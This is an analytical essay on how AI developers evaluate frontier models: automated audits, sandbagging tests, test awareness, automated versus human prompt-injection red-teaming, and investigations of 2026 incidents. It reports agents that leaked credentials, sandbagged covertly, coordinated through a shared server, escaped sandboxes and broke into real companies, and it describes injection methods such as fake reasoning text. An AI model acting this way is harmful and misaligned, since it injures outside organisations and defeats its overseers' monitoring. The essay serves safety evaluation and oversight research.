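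Saturation is the biggest problem in tests of automated AI research. OpenAI still has an unsaturated test, in which a model must diagnose 41 real bugs that took the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which is below the indicative threshold for High. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document of the same name, says that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated. The commentator thought Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

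In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and outside testing supported its conclusion. Anthropic released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Announcements* page.

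Attributing a change to AI takes a lot of judgement. Suppose a project that would have taken Anthropic ten weeks last year now takes five. The company may also have hired more engineers, bought more computing power or chosen an easier project, and someone has to estimate how much each contributed. This kind of measure is closer than a benchmark to what the threshold is about, but much harder for an outsider to reproduce.

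Surveys are another substitute. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic included a survey about its stronger model, Claude Mythos. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes an extreme gap between what respondents thought Mythos could already do and what they thought it would probably do within three months. They put its chances of handling ambiguous week-long tasks at nearly even, and most didn't expect it to become a complete replacement for an engineer. A survey can capture things a benchmark misses, such as how often a model needs correcting. But when asking about three months from now instead of today produces very different answers, the wording may influence the result as much as the model does. And when a company surveys its own staff, the people who know the model best also have an interest in the answer.

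Commentators disagree with Anthropic about whether such evidence is good enough. In February 2026, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* accepted the decision to release that model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5. When Opus 5 came out, thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* objected that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That criticism is too harsh, because measured development speed and outside testing are more than impressions. But Anthropic itself had misgivings about how subjective its assessments of Opus 4.6 were.

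Outside review can make those assessments less dependent on the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The evidence for the review included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Comparing a new model with a stronger one

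A company can avoid some testing by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's main conclusion in its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 was that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic used this as a reason to skip some manual testing. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi said he understood the decision but was unhappy with it because he thought testers needed the practice. OpenAI similarly didn't test GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, against the Critical threshold, because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test for the High threshold.

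This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. If a model does worse than its predecessor in every relevant test, a biologist's time is probably better spent on something other than examining it by hand. As a result, human effort varies a great deal between models, and the report on a minor release is a poor guide to how much hands-on work the company does overall.

When a model is assessed by comparing it with a stronger one, any uncertainty about the stronger model carries over. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to create novel biological weapons, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled this out for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had expressed some uncertainty about that earlier conclusion in the Mythos 5.1 *System Card*, published three weeks before, and comparing the two models didn't reduce it.

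The wording of a threshold also affects which of a model's weaknesses count. Anthropic used to describe the danger as a model significantly helping people make novel weapons. Earlier in 2026, it changed this to a model substituting for scarce human expertise, which, as thezvi pointed out, is harder for a model to meet. A model that makes too many mistakes to replace a leading virologist might still significantly help a competent one, so the same test results could support different decisions under the two wordings.

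### Models that question other models

Alignment tests depend more on automation than the other tests do, because serious misbehaviour is rare. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, restored each conversation up to the last step and had Astra continue from there. Another model simulated the tools Astra tried to use, and a monitor graded each result for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret credential and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

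Thirty-four cases in 54,218 is a rate of 0.06%, so a person who worked through 500 tasks by hand would probably have found none. The software makes careful human review possible by reducing the material to 34 transcripts, which people can read in a day or two. OpenAI published four of Astra's serious cases as examples but doesn't say whether its staff read them all.

In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model questions another, adapts to its answers and tries to draw out bad behaviour. *Section 4a*, part of a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or two per scenario. Anthropic had added real computer tools in a sandbox, so the audit could test what the model did as well as what it said. At an hour per session, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to audit one model this way.

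People still decide which scenarios matter and what counts as bad behaviour, and those choices can determine the result. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave a model a nearly impossible hacking task and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55% of the time and Astra never did. UK AISI also tested Astra on difficult hacking tasks, but in a simulation where the model's earlier attempts had failed and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500.

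Both tests ran without a person directing the model, but they could easily give a reader opposite impressions of Astra. Repeating OpenAI's test many more times would not have revealed what UK AISI found, because finding it took a different group of people with a different idea of what might go wrong.

Models used to grade other models may share their blind spots if the same company trained them on similar data, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems. They also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in many of its tests of whether Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. In one test, staff read the cases that the monitor had missed and found that most came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, not from hidden reasoning.

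OpenAI's search for jailbreaks is the largest automated effort for which it gives a compute figure, an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on one chip. The estimate covers only one part of the search and excludes the compute used by the attacking models. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations, which combined human expertise with automated tools, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This isn't a fair comparison of software and people, because OpenAI reports no hours for the people in either group and its internal attackers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies.

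### Whether testers draw out a model's full ability

A low score on any of these tests may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 failed to bring out everything the model could do. OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds with Astra where relevant, but for this reason it still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

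Refusals make the problem worse, so OpenAI counts each one as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, Astra answered 63% correctly. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%, moving it from below the 80% threshold to above it.

SecureBio corrects for refusals differently, by leaving out the questions a model declines. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10, its raw score is 50%. OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as correct, gives it 60%, and SecureBio's gives it about 56%. OpenAI's figure is a reasonable upper bound for a safety decision, but it becomes less informative as safety training leads models to refuse more questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%, whatever it knew. The better solution is to test a version of the model trained to help with every request,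 as OpenAI did for its Critical biology tests.

Elicitation is harder still if a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%, and a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

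Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. Sandbagging can't have hidden a higher rating for Astra in cyber, where OpenAI had already given it the top one. It matters far more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI relied on automated scores to conclude that Astra was below the High threshold. For Opus 4.6, thezvi reported, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. That is far more than most people would read, but this kind of check works only if the signs are visible in the transcript.

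### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo said that, given those rates and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it observed provided no substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

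OpenAI tried to reduce test awareness by building its 54,218 coding tasks from real work. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, provided that models write down their suspicions.

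Models don't always say so when they recognize a test. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words, and introduced more detailed ways of measuring it. If Astra's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is also weaker evidence than it would be for an earlier model, because Astra has more control over what it writes there. In reasoning of moderate length, it followed instructions about what to write 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and uses its findings alongside other evidence.

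A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified the flaws that gave them away. The results would be less worrying if Astra attacked targets beyond those permitted only when it correctly believed they weren't real. UK AISI was still investigating whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card, but it noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted targets.

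## Head-to-head comparisons of automated and human red-teamers

System cards rarely show whether software or people attack better, because the two usually work with different access, time and targets. A few contests have given both the same tasks. People won the contest that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in October 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that its software had beaten people by a wide margin.

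### The division of labour in 2024

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) credited people with finding a diverse range of problems and software with producing examples on a much larger scale. But automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work.

The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, which OpenAI released the same day, gives examples of both halves of this division. Human testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could compress or encrypt text for another to read. Human testers also found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3's protections against misleading images and self-harm imagery, and GPT-4 then wrote more prompts like theirs for a repeatable test.

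Ahmad and colleagues expected red-teaming to become harder for people over time, because more robust models take more effort to break and more capable ones take more expertise to judge. Human testing was also expensive and exposed testers to disturbing material. The researchers hoped that better automated methods would let people concentrate on the most valuable areas.

OpenAI was already trying to fix the lack of variety. In a study it published with the white paper, OpenAI used one model to brainstorm goals for an attacker and trained a second model to achieve them. It rewarded the second model for succeeding and for using attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

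A year later, people were still ahead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The contestants collectively broke all 29 and the best individual broke 75%, while the automated search broke 69%.

### Training by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models by prompt injection. The company described the method in a post, *GPT-Red* (2026). A research paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), gave a fuller account of its aims.

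GPT-Red learned through *self-play*, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. For example, an AI agent might have to summarise a user's inbox while GPT-Red controls the text of one email and tries to make the agent send a private file to a stranger. GPT-Red writes the email, observes what the agent does and tries again, earning a reward if the agent sends the file. The agent earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the summary. If it only had to resist, it could earn its reward by refusing to read any email.

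Training then reinforces whatever earned each model rewards, so the next round is harder for both. An attack stops earning GPT-Red rewards once the defenders have learned to resist it. This is a more natural way to get varied attacks than the 2024 method, which needed a separate reward for attacks that were different. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against a diverse population of defenders, presumably so that it couldn't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one model.

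Each of GPT-Red's training environments came with a threat model that specified what the attacker could control (a file, a web page banner or the output of a tool) and what it had to achieve, so GPT-Red didn't decide what counted as a failure.

OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as for some of its largest runs of *post-training*, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use its skills.

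### 84% against 13%

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI made an internal copy of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with support from government institutes and AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

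Each contestant controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing the attack in its final answer. In one scenario, the contestant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

OpenAI used GPT-5.1 as the target in its copy. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training, so memorization can't explain its higher success rate.

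The 13% is surprisingly low, because contestants in the public contest together broke at least 35% of the scenarios for every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share, and GPT-5.1's was higher. OpenAI's figure must therefore measure something different. It might be an average across individuals, or it might come from replaying old attacks, which often fail the second time. GPT-5.1 may also have been harder to break in OpenAI's copy, because the contest organisers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap or identify its "human red-teamers" in its post.

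The number of attempts matters too, because a scenario counts as broken after one success. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt in every scenario would break about 13% of scenarios with 14 attempts at each, and about 84% with 182. Two equally skilled attackers could produce OpenAI's result if one of them tried 13 times as often. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts for either side. The two percentages alone therefore can't establish that GPT-Red is much more skilled than the people it faced, though it may well be.

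OpenAI's other tests don't involve human opponents, but they make it less likely that the contest result is a fluke. In ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, it made a coding agent leak data more often than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to act as an attacker, and it used fewer tokens. This suggests that GPT-Red's special training improved its attacks beyond what general ability would achieve.

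GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tried attacks in a simulation, then used the best ones on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't report having asked a human attacker to try this, so a human might have managed it all too.

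### The sixfold improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol

On the same day, OpenAI announced another result that is easy to confuse with the contest's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An injection is usually called direct when the attacker writes to the model, and indirect when the attacker hides the instruction in something the model reads. The contest tested indirect injections against GPT-5.1, an older model.

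The sixfold fall is evidence that training against an automated attacker makes a model more robust. It is not evidence about whether people or software attack better, because a model could improve just as much by training on human attacks if people could write enough of them. OpenAI argues that people can't write enough, and that this is the main reason to automate.

GPT-5.6 Sol did even better against GPT-Red itself, which succeeded with only 0.05% of its direct injections. OpenAI measured this in environments that were new to the models, but GPT-Red had helped train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder pointed out that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 0.05% success rate would need almost 1,400 attempts for an even chance of breaking in, while one with a 3.8% rate would need 18, which a criminal could easily make with a script.

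A model can also appear robust because it refuses more requests. OpenAI tested for this and reported that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected.

### Anthropic's 24 comparisons

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic said that an automated red-teaming system it had built had outperformed its bug bounty, a goal it had aimed to meet by 1 January 2027. It compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

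The comparison used eight questions from the bounty and three generations of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's products, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. For each pair, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

| | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Anthropic's system |
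|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.1, acting as an agent | Three generations of classifiers |
| Task | Cause a specified harmful action | Get past the classifier on a specified question |
| Human side | "Human red-teamers" | Best submission to a bug bounty |
| Result | 84% of scenarios against 13% | 23 wins and one tie |
| Time | Not in the announcement | 24 to 48 hours against weeks to months |
| Number of attempts | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
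| Judge | OpenAI, on its own copy of a contest | Anthropic |

Anthropic gave its result in a single paragraph of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals. It promised a more detailed post, but as of 24 November the roadmap still listed that post as a future plan. The delay may be justified, because a full account of how to get past biological weapons classifiers would be dangerous. Anthropic could still publish the number of participants, the scoring rules and the amount of computing power without helping an attacker.

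### The odds of winning 23 times

If the system and the best human submission were equally likely to win each untied pair, and the pairs were independent, the system would have about a one in 8 million (1/2²³) chance of winning all 23.

The pairs almost certainly aren't independent. The three classifiers are successive versions of one product, so an attack that beats one will often beat the others, and a question that suits the system will suit it all three times. A more cautious count treats each of the eight questions as one trial. The system did better on all eight, including the one with the tie, which would happen by chance one time in 256 (2⁸).

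Even one in 256 may overstate the evidence, because if the system relied on a single technique that worked on all eight questions, the 24 results would amount to little more than one observation. But the figure is still good evidence that luck wasn't the main cause.

The result is weaker evidence about how often the system would win on new questions. A system that wins only 69% of the time would still win all eight once in 20 tries. With 23 independent wins, that figure would be 88%. Anthropic could estimate the win rate more precisely by adding new questions, while running the same eight against a fourth classifier would help much less.

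The coin-toss comparison understates Anthropic's result in one respect, because the system had to beat the best person each time. If 50 people and one program were all equally good, the program would come first in only about one contest in 51.

These calculations can't show whether the comparison was fair. If the judges favoured the system's style of answer, or the system had information that people lacked, the advantage would apply to all 24 pairs and repetition wouldn't reveal it.

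### How evenly the sides were matched

Anyone could enter Gray Swan's contest, and contestants varied widely in skill and effort. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked, with minor changes, across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single person. The best family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An average across all contestants would understate the skill of the people an AI developer would hire.

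The winner can depend on which human results are used for comparison. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues tested lost to the crowd and to the best individual, but it beat the other two people who attempted all 29 scenarios. It also ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people each made their own attempt. Anthropic used the best human submission, which is the more demanding standard, and OpenAI didn't specify in its post which standard it used.

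Anthropic's roadmap doesn't describe the people in its 2026 bounties either. Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to test an early prototype of its classifiers. It later ran a bounty with HackerOne, which organises such programmes, for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across many questions. People like these are probably better attackers than the average entrant in an open contest. Neither company's announcement reports a comparison of its software with its own full-time red-teamers, which would be the most useful comparison for deciding how to staff a team.

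Inside knowledge probably favoured the software in both cases. Gray Swan's contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and the action they had to cause, but not the full definitions of its tools or the models' names. GPT-Red, by contrast, had trained against a population of OpenAI's defenders. Gray Swan also gave each participating developer the complete record of attacks on its own models, so OpenAI could see what people had tried against GPT-5.1. There is no evidence that GPT-Red trained on that record, but its developers could have learned from it.

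Anthropic's engineers could likewise have studied the bounty submissions before they finished their system. The roadmap also doesn't explain how people competed against three generations of classifier. If Anthropic replayed submissions written for one generation against the next, the later classifiers might already have been trained on them, and people would have lost some of the pairs without a chance to respond.

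Time is hard to compare because Anthropic reports elapsed time, not labour. Someone who spends five hours a week on an eight-week bounty works 40 hours, about the same as the system's 24 to 48. The system may also have run thousands of attempts in parallel. It isn't clear whether the 24 to 48 hours cover each pair or the whole comparison. If they cover each pair and the system worked through the pairs in sequence, the total would be 24 to 48 days. Elapsed time may still matter most to a company that has to decide about a release next week.

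GPT-Red probably cost far more than Gray Swan's contest. Gray Swan's prize money was about $86 per contestant, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the organisers' staff and the cost of running the models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with the resources of a major training run. The higher cost is partly justified because GPT-Red can attack every future model, while a contest needs new prizes each time.

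Judging is more of a problem for Anthropic's result than for OpenAI's. In Gray Swan's contest, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored whether its answer concealed the attack. Gray Swan published the test environments, so outsiders can repeat the human side of the contest, though they can't run GPT-Red. Comparing the quality of answers about biological weapons, however, requires experts. Anthropic's test of success was whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, and Anthropic judged this itself. Independent biologists who didn't know which answers came from the system could settle the matter without the answers being published.

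### A new attack or a new kind of harm

OpenAI claims that software can now discover new types of attack, the task people did best in 2024. According to its post, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a "novel class" of direct prompt injection called Fake Chain-of-Thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had made a similar claim about an automated attacker that it trained to test its web browser, Atlas.

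The claim of novelty is doubtful. Four months before OpenAI's announcement, Dziemian and colleagues listed a strategy with the same name. They found it in nearly 14,000 submissions by human contestants, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified. Several OpenAI employees co-authored that paper, and one of them, Xiangyu Qi, also worked on GPT-Red. OpenAI dates the precursors of GPT-Red to the six months before July 2026, after the contest had ended.

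OpenAI may mean that the direct version was new, since the contestants used indirect injections. GPT-Red may also have arrived at the idea independently. But people had evidently already found the basic trick, and the software made it more effective. In the contest, the strategy succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, averaged over all 13 models. That average includes many clumsy attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with 95%, but the gap is very large.

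Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, described the model as an excellent optimiser, saying that compared with a human red-teamer it was "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) quotes the remark from MIT Technology Review. Nasr and colleagues had noticed something similar in their weaker search, which tried many approaches but, at a glance, none that was completely new.

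In both 2026 comparisons, people had decided in advance what counted as harm, and the software looked for ways to cause it. Even a completely new attack would therefore be a limited discovery. The testers who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice found a harm that nobody had listed. GPT-Red would have earned no reward for finding it unless somebody had already written an environment in which voice imitation counted as a failure.

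The contests didn't test whether software can find unforeseen harms, so their results don't rule it out. OpenAI's 2024 research showed on a small scale that a model can suggest goals as well as pursue them, although people had chosen the general subject. A model that reads a million transcripts might also notice odd behaviour that no person would see.

The published contests didn't test whether people are good at finding unforeseen problems either. The voice imitation example is memorable partly because it is a success, and nobody knows how many such problems human testers have missed. A fair contest would give people and software the same new product, an equal budget and no list of failures to look for. Judges who didn't know the source of each report would then rate how serious and how unexpected the problem was. This would be slow and the scoring subjective, which may be why the companies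 have published contests with fixed targets instead.

### Why people still attack the models

OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, partly because GPT-Red has known weaknesses. According to SiliconANGLE, it is poor at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited with attacks hidden in images, and OpenAI will leave both to human testers. Gray Swan's contest allowed the attacker only one turn, so the first weakness couldn't have lowered GPT-Red's score. A contest built around long conversations might have had a very different result.

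Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called OpenAI's results "very promising" but said human expertise remained critical. Lama Ahmad, lead author of OpenAI's white paper, said in an OpenAI Forum talk that people are essential for identifying nuanced risks. A program can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send a file, but whether an answer about an election is misleading depends on context that is much harder to turn into a reward.

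The developers also keep paying for human attacks. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection contest several times in 2026, including in July and August, after OpenAI had announced GPT-Red. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan's partners for these contests include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, Reflection and other frontier developers were co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that offered large prizes for prompt injections against the versions of agents that customers use. This spending suggests that GPT-Red has not made human attackers redundant, although contests also bring publicity and goodwill.

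These contests could provide better evidence than either announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol has trained extensively against GPT-Red, so the attacks that still work on it are disproportionately ones that GPT-Red failed to find or couldn't try. If a human crowd breaks such a model in ways that its automated attacker never did, people are contributing something that more computing power hasn't replaced. Otherwise, the case for paying the crowd is much weaker, at least for prompt injection.

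## Incident investigations: what happened when automated tests escaped supervision

Routine automated tests can run unsupervised for days. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into the systems of real companies. The investigations that followed are rare evidence about the work people do in running these tests, because they record who saw a warning, what they did about it, and how much material nobody had read.

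### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were being tested on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI later used on Astra. OpenAI ran the agents with some safeguards off, and each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a server that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board.

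People noticed parts of this at least three times before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the server. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

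The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch a day later, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to investigate the agents' activity, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the intrusion.

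Nine days had passed since the first break-in at Hugging Face and 69 since the first note. Nobody had understood everything the agents were doing, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is less exact, describing two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing.

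On 27 June, the monitoring software worked but people made the wrong decision, so more software would not have fixed the problem. One possible reason for the mistake is that hacking tests produce alarming network traffic even when they are going well, so a responder who traces an alarm to one may think the test explains it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

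### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

OpenAI let outsiders examine one week of these events. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

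The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, but three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days. The 583 hours don't include reading the agents' written reasoning, which is presumably much longer than their messages.

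The investigators considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected it if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

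Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. That left out May and June, when staff saw the earlier signs. The evidence about who was watching therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which describes its responders only as a group. It is unclear whether anyone who understood the evaluation took part in the decision on 27 June.

### Anthropic and the connection nobody had checked

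OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, Claude had reached the internet from test environments built by Irregular and broken into three organisations. In the most serious incident, which involved four runs, Claude extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

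Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

AI agents did much of the searching in July, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in September.

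Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and in the second, Claude reviewed them. At a minute each, one person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Studying the first three closely was much slower. Anthropic mainly read what each model had done and written, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

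| | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July 2026 | Earliest in April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Developer found out | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Time unnoticed | 9 days | Up to about three months | About seven months |
| What led to the discovery | An internal alert, then contact with the victim | OpenAI's disclosure | Gathering transcripts for METR |

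Neither developer caught a break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems, but the two victims Anthropic could reach from its first three incidents had noticed nothing.

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Its prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but Irregular's environments did, and neither company knew. Irregular said little in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the company thanking Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency" and reported that both companies were still investigating.

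ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also links Irregular to incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach relays the company's clarification that OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. A specialist contractor lets several developers share scarce expertise, but its mistakes may affect all of them. Its engineers don't appear in any developer's headcount, even though the safety of these tests depended on their work.

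### What evaluation engineering had missed

Many of the faults were mundane. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, although OpenAI's later test of Astra used 869. No model has solved any of 198 tasks in the full benchmark, and its creators say that some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that these tasks were a significant reason agents started probing their sandboxes. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so the long runs that OpenAI used to bring out its models' full ability added to the risk.

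Claude also faced broken tasks. In the January incident, the model accidentally disabled its target and then tried eight times to abandon the task, according to SC Media, but the test gave it no way to stop. In another incident, the target shut down after 24 hours while the model kept working. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and one fictional company had the same name as a real company's website.

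An engineer with a checklist could have found most of these problems, and some of the fixes are as small as rewording a sentence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the model has a reason to treat everything it finds online as part of the exercise.

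Both companies also had monitoring, but they had directed it elsewhere. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents used inside the company, and less on research runs. Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April, but admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A test range had seemed low-risk because the companies in it were fictional.

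### Stronger sandboxes and people on call

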